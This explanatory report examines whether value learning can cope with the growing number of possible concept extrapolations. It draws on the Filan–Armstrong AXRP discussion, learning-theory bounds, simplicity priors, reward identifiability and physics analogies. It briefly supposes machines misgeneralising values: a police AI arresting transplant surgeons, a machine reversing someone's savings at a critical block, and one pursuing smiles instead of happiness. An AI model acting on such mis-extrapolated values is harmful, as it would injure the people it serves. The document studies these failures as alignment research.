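# Can value learning cope with combinatorially many concept extrapolations?

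## What is the problem of multiplying extrapolations?

Value learning tries to build machines that infer what people want from evidence, such as labels, choices or statements, so that nobody has to specify it by hand. The evidence always comes from a limited range of situations, so the machine has to extrapolate to others, and there is usually more than one way to do so. Two extrapolations can fit all the evidence so far and still disagree about a case nobody has met. Every new property of the world that the machine learns to represent adds more possible extrapolations. The problem of multiplying extrapolations is the worry that this growth makes value learning impossible.

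This form of the worry comes from *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI safety. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether the growing number of possible extensions amounts to an impossibility result. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and by then at the company Aligned AI, thought it did not. The exchange was quick and informal, and following it requires knowing a few terms.

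### Features, splintering and extrapolation

A feature is a property of a situation that a model of the world can represent and on which a value might depend, such as the colour of a car or the temperature of a room. Ordinary words mostly stand for bundles of features that happen to occur together, but those features can stop occurring together. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use death as their example in *Concept Extrapolation*. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart. This was easy to check, and the other features of death accompanied it, since the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced, and some people whose hearts had stopped were walking around the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering, the breakdown of features or concepts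 when one model of the world replaces another.

Concept extrapolation repairs a concept by extending it from the situations where someone learned it to situations where its old definition no longer settles whether it applies. Doctors did this to the concept of death when they adopted brain death as a criterion, and they would have to do it again if somebody found a way to rebuild brains. Many cases are trivial. Armstrong counts even recognising a car in a new colour as concept extrapolation, at the easy end of a scale that runs to a complete change in what a theory takes to exist. Sometimes a concept can legitimately be extended in two ways. "Temperature" once meant how hot or cold the day felt. One extension of that idea is the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and another is the neuroscience of how warmth feels.

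Repairing a concept on which values or reward functions rest is called value extrapolation (a reward function is the rule that scores outcomes for a machine). Armstrong's example is human rights. He says they have extended fairly easily to the modern world because the line between humans and everything else is clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the line would be less clear, because they might have been intelligent in a different way and might not have valued some of the things that other humans value. People could then draw the boundary wide. They could also decide never to create edge cases that do not exist yet, such as chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence.

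In this report, a candidate is an extrapolation that agrees with all the evidence so far. Machine-learning researchers speak of underspecification when several candidates fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, and of distribution shift when the situations a system encounters later differ from those in its training data. The problem arises when the two occur together. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier trained to tell wolves from foxes using pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may well learn to tell white backgrounds from green ones instead, and nobody will notice until it is given a picture of a wolf on grass.

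New features do not always cause problems, though. *Reward splintering for AI design*, an online post, describes a small case of value learning in which a machine talks to people who afterwards click either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The machine then discovers more features. Whether the person arrived in a good mood helps to predict the click but raises no doubt about what the reward is. Whether the person smiled does raise doubt, because smiles and happy clicks coincide almost perfectly in the early data, and the reward could depend on either. This ambiguity is harmless until the two diverge, which happens once smiling people leave without filling in the survey and bored people click at random.

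A later feature can also merge candidates. In another of the post's examples, a machine gets rewards for making people happy and for enforcing the law, but no guidance for when the two conflict. If it then forms a concept of its programmers' approval, it can treat happiness and law enforcement as two things they approve of, and infer a reward that also covers the conflict. The post therefore measures splintering by how far maximising a blend of the candidates departs from maximising each one separately. By this measure, even a thousand candidates are no problem if they all recommend the same action, but the problem may be serious with only two if they recommend opposite actions.

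### Armstrong's formal picture

Armstrong has tried to put all of this into one mathematical form. A model, as Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, a set of lecture slides, defines it, is a triple M = (F, E, Q):

- F is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values. The feature "temperature", for example, can take any positive number.
- E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers.
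- Q is a probability distribution over the environments, possibly an incomplete one. It records which feature values tend to go together.

The triple has no separate place for equations such as a gas law. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a review by a category theorist (category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the translations between them), points out that Q holds only a model's predictions, so two sets of equations with the same predictions count as one model. The reviewer thinks this is a wise choice because it avoids tying the formalism to any one notation.

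A change of model is a translation, given by a relation r that pairs environments in the old model with environments in the new one. If one old environment corresponds to many new ones, the change is a refinement; if many detailed environments collapse into one, it is a coarse-graining. In the simplest case, the probabilities must also satisfy Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) for any set A of old environments, so the new environments corresponding to A are together at least as probable as A was. The same must hold in the other direction. In Armstrong's account, most changes of model are refinements followed by an improvement in Q.

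The example of death shows where the extra candidates come from. Suppose the old model has one feature, whether the heart has stopped, and the new model adds another, whether the brain has died. There are now four environments. Hearts and brains used to fail together, so the old evidence covers only two of them, the one where both work (alive) and the one where both have failed (dead). Each of the other two could be classified as alive or dead, which makes four candidates: "dead when the heart stops", "dead when the brain dies", "dead when both fail" and "dead when either fails". If the new model adds a third yes-or-no feature that also moved in step with the others in the old evidence, six environments are open and there are 64 candidates, with no basis in the old definition for choosing among them.

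The formalism describes this situation but does not resolve it. Armstrong lists its weaknesses: features fit poorly into the category theory and improvements to Q are not part of it, so transitions between models are not so easy to understand. The reviewer raises a more basic problem, which is that a relation gives a strict yes or no about which environments are compatible, while Q allows degrees. Once two models disagree about the world, it is no longer clear what the relation represents. So there is no agreement yet on what counts as a proper translation. This matters for Filan's question because *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* mentions "no-go theorems", proofs that a given procedure must fail under certain conditions, as a result one might hope to get from a settled version of the theory. Armstrong told Filan that the existing version is so general that one can easily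 write down toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails because there are too many options and mistakes do too much damage. He concluded that experiments would be needed to find out which kind of world this is.

### The blockchain objection

In the AXRP interview, Filan based his objection on the many clock-like quantities in the world that keep increasing. His example was the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, the public ledger of that currency's transactions. The blockchain is longer than ever before on nearly every day, so its length keeps taking values outside all past evidence. Any concept could continue as normal when the next block arrives, or it could flip to its opposite. Filan asked whether this means that models are splintering all the time.

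Armstrong said yes. He said the space of potential extrapolations is always huge and growing, but the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He was looking for only some of the extrapolations of human values that people would find adequate and could survive.

Filan asked whether there was some sort of impossibility result here, since a new feature can make no difference to anything people care about, like one more block, or an enormous difference, like turning off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong answered that human judgment tells these two cases apart very clearly, but admitted that relying on human judgment is part of the difficulty. He compared the problem to physics, where adding atoms to a room makes the number of possible arrangements explode, and physicists cope by simplifying or by taking statistical combinations. He thought people could cope in the moral world too, for instance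 by combining the candidates conservatively, with diminishing returns for each, as in a sum of their logarithms, so that no candidate scores very badly.

Filan replied with the example of a bank balance. Suppose that under one candidate a high balance is always good, while under another it is good only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, after which a low balance is good. Past that length, the two candidates have no good outcome in common, so there is nothing to trade off. Armstrong conceded much of this. He called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method" and said it does not really work for strictly antagonistic values. But he argued that a preference that is going to flip should leave some trace beforehand, such as a remark about cashing out on a certain date. Without any trace, he would ignore the possibility, just as people assume that the laws of nature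 will not reverse tomorrow.

Filan said the correct extrapolation is obvious: anyone who wanted a higher balance before the new block still wants one after it. The example is awkward because people find it so easy. A machine that could not handle it would go wrong every day, and Filan wanted to know what in the machine's design would make it get the answer right. Armstrong's remark that the acceptable extrapolations do not multiply is only part of a reply. If their number stays the same while the number of possible extrapolations grows, the machine is less likely to find an acceptable one by chance, so something else has to lead it there.

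### Three questions inside the dispute

Filan and Armstrong moved between three questions that can have different answers: whether there is enough evidence to choose one candidate, whether there is enough computation to handle so many candidates, and whether a mixture of them is good enough when nobody can choose.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every distribution in the training set. An agent trained in such an environment may, but need not, pursue the wrong objective elsewhere with its abilities intact. Filan's two bank balances are ambiguous in the same way up to the block where they diverge, and more data of the same kind from before that block will never distinguish them. The problem also arises with everyday concepts. *What is a definition, how can it be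 extrapolated?* describes a rule that correctly identifies the dogs among its original examples but, in a wider environment, classifies black rocks as dogs and white poodles as something else.

So any reason to favour the ordinary candidate has to come from elsewhere. Armstrong pointed to simplicity, to the fact that other human values do not suddenly reverse, and to meta-preferences (preferences about what one's preferences should be), since most people would not want their values to flip at some block. Filan called this sort of thing a prior, meaning the weight each candidate has before anyone looks at the evidence. Much of their disagreement was about whether Armstrong's sources can supply a good prior.

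Computation is a separate problem from evidence. A machine with all the evidence it needs could still run out of memory if it tried to list every candidate individually. Even unlimited memory and time would not help it choose between two candidates that match every observation and have equal weight. The comparison with atoms mainly addresses the memory problem, since physicists do not track each atom, and it is less clear that it helps with tied candidates. Filan raised one case in which limited computation also limits the evidence. Nobody can show a person a fully worked-out world with a longer blockchain and ask for a verdict, because producing the extra blocks means solving hard computational problems. Armstrong was not persuaded. He had understood Filan's description without the blocks, and any chaotic process could replace the blockchain and be treated as noise.

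The remaining option is to mix the candidates. Armstrong's example was the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives. Most people have never worked this out and could settle on several answers, but most of those answers do not lead to a world without art or a world without living people. Where values have diminishing returns, a compromise can serve all of them tolerably well, and it may not matter much that nobody has found the exact rate of exchange. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends a conservative mix when meta-preferences themselves become ambiguous and there is nothing further to learn. Mixing candidates is much less demanding for a machine than finding the one right candidate, but it requires some control over which candidates are included. The mix would have to exclude candidates such as the one in which someone wants a high bank balance until a certain block and a low one ever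 after.

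## Does the sheer number of candidates defeat learning?

Filan's worry starts from the number of candidates, which can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a machine describes the world with n features, each either present or absent. Then there are 2^n possible situations. If a value only sorts situations into good and bad, there are 2^(2^n) candidate rules for sorting them, since each situation can be classified independently of the others. Each distinct situation that a person labels halves the number of rules that still fit, so 2^(2^n − m) candidates remain after m such labels.

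Three features give eight possible situations and 256 possible rules, and four labels cut these to 16 candidates. Suppose the machine then learns to represent a fourth feature, which has the same setting in all four labelled situations. There are now 16 situations, 12 of them unlabelled, so there are 4,096 candidates. Each of the earlier 16 candidates splits into 256, one for every way to label the eight situations where the new feature takes its other setting. Only 16 of the 4,096 ignore the new feature.

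Real problems have far more than four features. On AXRP, Armstrong described a task of sorting pictures that show either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a machine could sort the pictures just as well by any single curve of either digit, so there are hundreds of possible features. Even ten yes-or-no features allow more than 10^308 rules.

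A learner with no preference among the candidates cannot generalise beyond the situations it has labels for. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) includes such a learner for comparison in a study of neural networks. It faced seven binary features, and therefore 128 situations, received the right answers for 64 of them, and picked at random among the 2^64 rules (about 2 × 10^19) that fit. On the other 64 situations it did no better than chance. This was inevitable, because for every rule that classes an unlabelled situation as good, another classes it as bad and agrees with the first everywhere else. If all the rules have equal weight, the labels therefore give no information about that situation.

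### What the count costs in evidence

Learning theory, the mathematics of how much data a learner needs, has a standard result for a finite set of rules. Suppose that one rule in the set is right, that the labelled examples come independently from some distribution of situations, and that the learner picks any rule that agrees with all of them. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of situations from that same distribution. A bad rule survives one example with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the set H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

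m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The number of rules enters only through its logarithm, because each further example removes a fixed share of the bad rules that are left.

How much this helps depends on the set. The figures below are for an error of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

| Rules in the set | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| All rules on 20 features | 2^1,048,576 | about 73 million |
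| Rules that use at most three of 20 features | at most 291,840 | about 1,560 |
| Rules that use at most three of 1,000 features | at most 43 billion | about 2,750 |
| Rules that use at most three of a million features | at most 4 × 10^19 | about 4,820 |

The top row is hopeless because twenty features make only about a million situations, and the bound requires many more examples than that. The bound is pessimistic, and a learner that memorised the labels and guessed everywhere else would need roughly 4 million examples if all situations were equally common. But by then it would have seen about 98% of the situations and would still be guessing about the rest.

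The other rows, where each rule depends on only three features, are quite different. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features out of 20, and 256 rules for each choice, which gives 291,840 rules. With 1,000 features there are over a hundred thousand times as many rules, but the learner needs fewer than twice as many examples. Doubling the number of features requires about 200 more examples, and going from 1,000 features to 1,001 requires less than a third of one. So if values are sparse, meaning they depend on only a few features, the number of examples needed grows logarithmically with the number of features. This is a good reply to the claim that combinatorial growth alone makes value learning impossible. It leaves open whether human values are sparse, and how long a machine would take to search through 166 million sets of three features.

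### Features that never varied

The bound covers errors only on situations from the same distribution as the training data. In Filan's bank balance example, the ordinary rule uses one feature, the balance, and the rule that flips at a certain block uses two. A limit of three features allows both, so sparsity does not exclude the second. Neither rule makes an error on training data from before that block, so the bound holds for both at any sample size, although they disagree about every balance afterwards.

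*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an online post, discusses two other ways of learning that might get around this. One is online learning, in which the machine guesses about each situation and then sees the right answer. For some sets of rules, mathematicians can prove a limit on how many more mistakes the machine makes than the best rule in the set. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, so it holds under distribution shift. But it does not restrict when the mistakes occur, and one could fall on a pivotal decision. For example, the machine could reverse someone's savings at the critical block and learn from the complaint, and this would count as only one mistake.

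In active learning, the machine asks about situations where the candidates disagree. If every question splits the candidates in half, about 36 questions are enough to find the right rule among the 43 billion that use three of 1,000 features, far fewer than 2,750 random examples. The post points out that an even split may not exist. Suppose the set contains one ordinary rule and many others that each differ from it in a single situation. If the ordinary rule is right, each question removes at most one wrong rule.

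If Filan's flips are permanent, one question about a distant block can rule out many of them. Someone who would still want a high balance at block two million has ruled out every permanent flip before it. If a value might reverse for one block and then return to normal, the machine would need to ask about every block. Both cases also require people to give reliable answers about a future they can only hear described, and Filan and Armstrong disagreed about whether people can do that.

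In the comments on the post, a reader suspected that the result depends mostly on the choice of the set H. The author replied that a set tends to be either hard to split evenly or not very general, but that if it contains the right rule, the machine can at least fail gracefully by reporting its uncertainty. That is an advantage for value learning, but a machine that considered every possible flip would be uncertain about nearly everything.

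### Weighing rules by their simplicity

A limit of three features excludes the right rule if that rule happens to use four. A prior is gentler, because it can include every rule and give some of them very little weight. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the success of large neural networks this way. He relies on a bound that holds for any countable set of rules, including an infinite one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

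R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here R(h) is the expected loss on new examples, R̂(h) is the average loss on the n training examples, Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, and P(h) is the rule's prior weight. The number of rules no longer appears in the bound because the proof gives each rule a share of the permitted failure probability δ in proportion to its prior weight. The weights sum to at most one, so the shares sum to at most δ, however many rules there are.

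A common choice is to give a rule the weight 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Then ln(1/P(h)) equals K ln 2, so the bound depends on the rule's description length instead of the number of candidates. For a learner that makes no mistakes on its training data, this weighting turns the earlier bound into (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε. At the same error and confidence, a rule of 100 bits needs about 7,200 examples and a rule of 1,000 bits about 70,000. The sparse rules in the table are a special case with short descriptions. Specifying a rule that uses three features takes about 18 bits when there are 20 features to choose from and about 35 bits when there are 1,000.

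Wilson stresses that the bound holds even if the true rule is nothing like what the prior favours, though it then becomes loose. He illustrates the general idea with curve fitting. A 15th-order polynomial can bend in many ways, and with little data it usually bends too much. Wilson adds a penalty that increases with the order of each term, so that the curve uses the higher terms only when they are needed to fit the data. On three test problems, this penalised curve did as well as or better than both a second-order curve and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size.

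Neural networks appear to have a similar bias toward simple rules, even without an added penalty. Mingard and colleagues measured this bias in the world of seven features and 128 situations, where there are 2^128 rules, or about 3 × 10^38. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule the network computed each time. Simple rules came up far more often, and the probability of a rule with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of rules with complexity K grows as 2^K, which offsets that fall, so the network is about equally likely to produce a rule at any level of complexity.

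The researchers then weakened the preference by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution. The simplest rules were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average rule, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of complex rules. After training on 64 situations, this network did much worse than the original on the other 64 whenever the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both did badly. So the number of candidates matters, because a preference for simplicity has to be strong enough to offset it.

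In another experiment that bears directly on Filan's question, they limited the complexity of the rules the learners could use, then gradually raised the limit to let in more rules. The error grew steadily for the learner without preferences. Once the limit had passed the complexity of the true rule, the error hardly changed for the network with the strong preference, because it rarely chose the added rules.

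### Simplicity under distribution shift

None of this gives a guarantee for shifted data. Mingard and colleagues define the problem so that training and test situations come from one distribution, and the expected loss in Wilson's theorem is also an average over the distribution behind the training examples. Wilson does discuss extrapolation, by which he means predictions far from the data, and says it requires a network to learn which things are similar for the task. In his example, a network that has learned to judge the angle of a face can recognise a rotation of 60 degrees after seeing only distant angles. This shows that extrapolation is possible in one case where the right continuation is fairly clear, but he offers no bound on how often it succeeds.

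An earlier version of the Boolean study is more explicit about what remains unknown. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) write in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that simplicity is probably one of many preferences built into neural networks, and that the full question of why they generalise so well is still open. They add that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex rules hard to find.

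A simplicity prior can still rank rules after a shift, even if no theorem guarantees that it will rank the correct one first. In Filan's example it does. The flipped rule needs a program that contains the ordinary rule, an instruction to reverse it, and the number of the block. Naming one of the first million blocks takes about 20 bits, so on average each such flip has less than a millionth of the ordinary rule's weight. The flips' combined weight is also small, because the different block numbers have to share a fixed amount of weight. If the instruction to reverse takes ten bits, all the flips together weigh about a thousandth as much as the ordinary rule, however long the blockchain becomes. (The exact figures depend on the programming language.) This partly answers Filan's question of what in a machine's design would make it get the easy case right, although the preference is built into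 the machine rather than learned from data.

The same preference for simplicity does harm with wolves and foxes, because "white background" is a simpler rule than any decent description of a wolf. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this is typical of hard problems. Nature took millions of years to solve the problems that interest machine-learning researchers, so a trivial solution is probably a shortcut that works only in the training context, even if it does well on held-out test data. The paper therefore recommends a prior against simple solutions. One of its methods checks whether a dataset contains a shortcut by using a low-capacity network, which should be too weak to solve a hard problem.

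These two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A simplicity prior penalizes a rule that adds an arbitrary exception to the right answer, because the exception makes the rule longer. But it favors a crude substitute that is shorter than the right answer. Value learning has to deal with both kinds of error. For example, a machine might pursue smiles instead of happiness because smiles are easier to describe, and putting more weight on simplicity would make that mistake worse.

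### When several rewards fit perfectly

Value learning also differs from sorting pictures in that people rarely label things as good or bad. More often the machine sees what people do, or which of two outcomes they prefer, and has to infer a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what an infinite amount of such evidence can show. Usually several reward functions still fit, so the paper calls the reward partially identifiable, meaning that the data can only narrow it down to a group.

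Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the machine will do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat the source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward into data, and the application as a function g that turns a reward into, for example, a plan of action. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data under f also produce the same output under g.

Some very large groups are harmless in this sense. Suppose we assign a number Φ(s) to every state s of the world and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the machine discounts the next step. Over any endless course of action, the discounted additions sum to −Φ at the starting state. Every plan from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. Because there are infinitely many ways to choose Φ, infinitely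 many rewards fit the behaviour of a perfectly rational person, and the same actions are best under all of them in any environment.

Other groups are harmless only as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to outcome A half the time and to outcome B the other half. If one reward function gives A one point more and B one point less than another does, the action's average reward is the same under both, and a rational expert would act identically. If A starts to occur nine times in ten, the two averages differ by 0.8 points. Skalse and colleagues note that changing a reward function in this way can also give any reward to transitions that are impossible in the training environment. A new feature often makes such a transition possible. Nobody could transplant a heart in a world without heart surgery, so people's behaviour in that world fits every possible judgement about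 heart transplants.

### Values and irrationality

The machine might use a simplicity prior to choose among the remaining rewards if it knew how people turn what they want into what they do. But people are not perfectly rational, and their mistakes are systematic, so the machine has to infer their values and their irrationality together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem remains even if the machine knows exactly how a person would act in every situation its model covers.

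They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and stupidity. A pair is compatible with the behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Using earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the machine does, some reward function will make its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

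Theorems of this type usually stop being a threat once there is a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here it does not help. Take someone who always chooses the higher bank balance. Besides the obvious explanation, there are three degenerate ones:

- The person wants nothing, and has a planner that produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and is perfectly rational about it.
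- The person wants, at each moment, to avoid exactly what they are doing, and always picks the worst option.

All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward yields the behaviour π in one short step, and another short step turns π into any of the three. Each is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest compatible pair, provided that the programming language can express these steps briefly.

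The obvious explanation still fits the behaviour if we reverse both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its opposite. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. For example, someone who wants a high balance and pursues it sensibly acts exactly like someone who wants a low balance and is wrong about everything. The second description is only a couple of minus signs longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

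The proof covers the degenerate explanations and the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that human bias is full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and seem to do so more strongly for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. And people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for extracting someone's values from their behaviour. This is suggestive, though the failure to find such a method is weak evidence that none exists. The mirror image is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

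The difficulty arises even with one feature and one choice, so it does not depend on the number of features. Better data would not remove it, because the machine in the theorem can already predict everything the person does. The theorem therefore supports Filan's suspicion that value learning might face an impossibility result, but for a reason unrelated to the blockchain.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that value learning is impossible. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a small number of them into the machine. One common choice is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually pick better options and make random errors. This excludes the mirror image, but a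 machine that relies on it will misread anyone who makes the same mistake repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is more promising to start from noisy rationality and let the machine adjust its model of the planner to fit the person's systematic errors.

Armstrong's later argument that a coming flip should leave a trace also needs an assumption of this kind. A remark about cashing out is more behaviour, and the machine can treat it as evidence of a flip only if it already assumes that what people say is related to what they want.

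## How does physics handle combinatorial explosion?

Armstrong's reply to Filan was about the atoms in a room, but coins are a simpler example. If N coins stand for N atoms and each lands heads or tails, there are 2^N possible arrangements, and every extra coin doubles the number. Physicists call a full specification of which side each coin landed on a microstate. A macrostate gives only a summary, such as the number of heads, so it covers many microstates at once. Moving from microstates to macrostates is called coarse-graining.

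A hundred coins have about 1.3 × 10^30 microstates but only 101 macrostates, which differ enormously in size. Only one microstate has 100 heads, while about 10^29 have exactly 50. Entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of microstates in a macrostate (physicists also multiply by a constant), so it is 0 for 100 heads and about 67 for 50 heads.

If the coins are fair and independent, every microstate is equally likely, so the coins nearly always land in one of the large macrostates near half heads. For N coins, the fraction of heads averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. This is 0.05 for 100 coins and 5 × 10^−13 for 10^24 coins, roughly the number of molecules in 40 litres of air. The chance of at least 60% heads is about 3% with 100 coins and one in seven billion with 1,000. Adding coins therefore makes the exact arrangement harder to predict but the fraction of heads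 easier. Predicting the fraction doesn't require searching through the arrangements, because almost all of them have almost the same fraction of heads.

### From bouncing atoms to gas laws

Armstrong's example on AXRP was a gas. An old model has three features, pressure P, volume V and temperature T, related by the ideal gas law PV = NkT, where N is the number of atoms and k is a constant. A newer model has only atoms bouncing around.

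We can derive the old law from the new model. Suppose an atom of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L is moving toward one wall at speed v. Each bounce reverses its motion and gives the wall momentum 2mv. The atom returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the forces of N atoms and dividing by the wall's area L² gives a pressure of Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the atoms. Temperature is proportional to the same average, with m⟨v²⟩ = kT, so PV = NkT. The law doesn't depend on the atoms' positions, and it depends on their speeds only through an average that, like the fraction of heads, hardly varies when N is large.

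Real atoms take up room and attract each other. The van der Waals law corrects for both:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT.

Here b is the volume that each atom makes unavailable to the others, and a measures the strength of the attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the ideal law predicts a pressure of about 24.9 bar and the van der Waals law about 22.4. Armstrong attributed the correction to the presence of different types of atoms, but it comes from interactions between atoms, since a mixture of atoms that don't interact still obeys the ideal law. His main point still holds, because a full description of the force between two molecules needs a whole curve, yet two numbers capture most of its effect on the pressure.

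When the gas is thin, both corrections become negligible and the old law holds again. Armstrong thinks extrapolation is usually this easy in physics because everyday concepts approximate a surprisingly simple underlying reality. He does not expect the same of values, which he says are clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined utility function. Even in physics, some old concepts, such as the ancient Greeks' elements of air and fire, do not correspond to anything in modern theory, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond has survived. Armstrong's slides on generalised models similarly describe honour-based, religious and utilitarian moralities as sharing many conclusions but having incompatible concepts and premises. A machine could therefore rely on the shared conclusions in familiar cases and still have no common theory to extend to new ones.

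### Why most details drop out

Renormalisation is a general method physicists use to find out which details of a system matter at large scales. A magnet, for example, can be modelled as a grid of spins that each point up or down, with numbers called couplings that describe how strongly nearby spins influence each other. Physicists keep only some of the spins, or replace each small block with one average spin, and work out which couplings would produce the same behaviour on the coarser grid. When they repeat this many times, most couplings shrink toward zero, and these are called irrelevant. The few that grow are called relevant, and they control the magnet's large-scale behaviour. Two materials made of quite different atoms can behave alike because they differ only in irrelevant couplings.

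*Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) notes that the method usually works only for systems with an emergent scale invariance (they look statistically the same at every magnification) or a related symmetry, so it shouldn't be expected to work directly on human values. But in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) found a way to measure the method's effect that also applies to systems where the method itself does not.

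Physicists have used the Fisher information matrix, which records how much the probabilities of the observations change when a model's parameters change slightly. Its eigenvalues rank combinations of parameters. A combination with a large eigenvalue is "stiff", meaning that a small change to it shows up clearly in the data. One with a small eigenvalue is "sloppy". If one combination has an eigenvalue 10^10 times smaller than another's, estimating that combination takes 10^10 times more data, but it also matters 10^5 times less to the model's behaviour.

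One of their models had particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters gave the chances of staying put or moving up to three sites either way. After one time step, an observer could measure all seven equally well. After several steps, the rate at which particles were created and their average drift became easier to measure, the rate of spreading became harder, and finer details of the hops became harder still.

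For example, suppose one kind of particle moves by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 sites at each step, with equal probability, and another moves by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3, also with equal probability. After one step the difference is obvious, because none of the second kind are two sites from the start. But for both kinds, the movement per step has an average of zero and a variance of 4. After 100 steps, both produce a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 sites, and the curves differ by only about 0.04% at the peak.

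Machta and colleagues also simulated a magnet with 64 × 64 spins and 13 parameters at its critical point, the temperature at which it is about to become magnetised. As they hid more of the spins from the observer, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external magnetic field stayed easy to measure, while the other parameter combinations became less and less important. Models of radioactive decay, cell signalling and a neural network had similar hierarchies of importance, but researchers often cannot simplify such models systematically because the models lack a clear gap between small and large scales.

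This result is closer to Filan's problem than the coin example is. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression. State-space compression summarises the possible states of one system, as the fraction of heads does. Parameter-space compression occurs when many different models share one large-scale description. Filan was worried about the number of possible rules for valuing the world, and a rule corresponds to a model rather than a state. If most differences between candidate rules were sloppy, a machine could leave them unresolved because they would hardly affect its choices.

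Measuring diffusion in water cannot reveal the bond angle of a water molecule, but nobody needs that angle to predict the diffusion. Not knowing it is harmless only while the questions stay the same, since explaining the structure of ice does require the angle. The block at which Filan's bank balance preference flips is an extreme case. If the flip leaves no earlier trace, that parameter is perfectly sloppy until the blockchain reaches the block, and decisive afterwards.

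### Do values meet the same conditions?

The coin and gas calculations work because they concern bulk quantities, symmetry or dynamics justifies the weights on the microstates, the parts depend only weakly on each other, and nobody is selecting unusual states. Values meet some of these conditions better than others.

Many moral questions concern bulk quantities. A health minister comparing two vaccination programmes can work with expected deaths, and candidates that disagree slightly about each patient may still agree about the total. Other questions depend on a single fact. A patient's consent can determine whether an operation is a rescue or an assault, even if every other feature of the operation stays the same. Machta and colleagues warn that no hierarchy can be expected when an experiment measures one parameter at a time. A question about consent is rather like such an experiment, and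 averaging over the other features will not answer it.

The weights are a harder problem. The fraction of heads among many fair coins settles near 0.5, but if the coins land heads nine times in ten, it settles near 0.9 just as reliably. A large number of coins therefore makes the prediction precise, but the weights determine whether it is correct. Symmetry supports equal weights for the two sides of a fair coin. In a gas, collisions keep redistributing energy among the atoms, and a physicist who used the wrong weights would predict the wrong pressure and discover the error by measuring it. No comparable process moves people through all the candidate values, so a machine has to get its weights from somewhere else.

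Even a slight correlation limits how much averaging helps. If every pair of coins has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the fraction of heads never falls below 0.05, so a trillion of these coins give no more precise an average than 100 independent ones. Candidates for a human value are likely to be much more strongly correlated, because a machine builds them all from the same evidence and the same features. It would be a serious mistake to count a million candidates as independent estimates if they all rely on smiles to recognise happiness, because they will all go wrong together when people start smiling for another reason.

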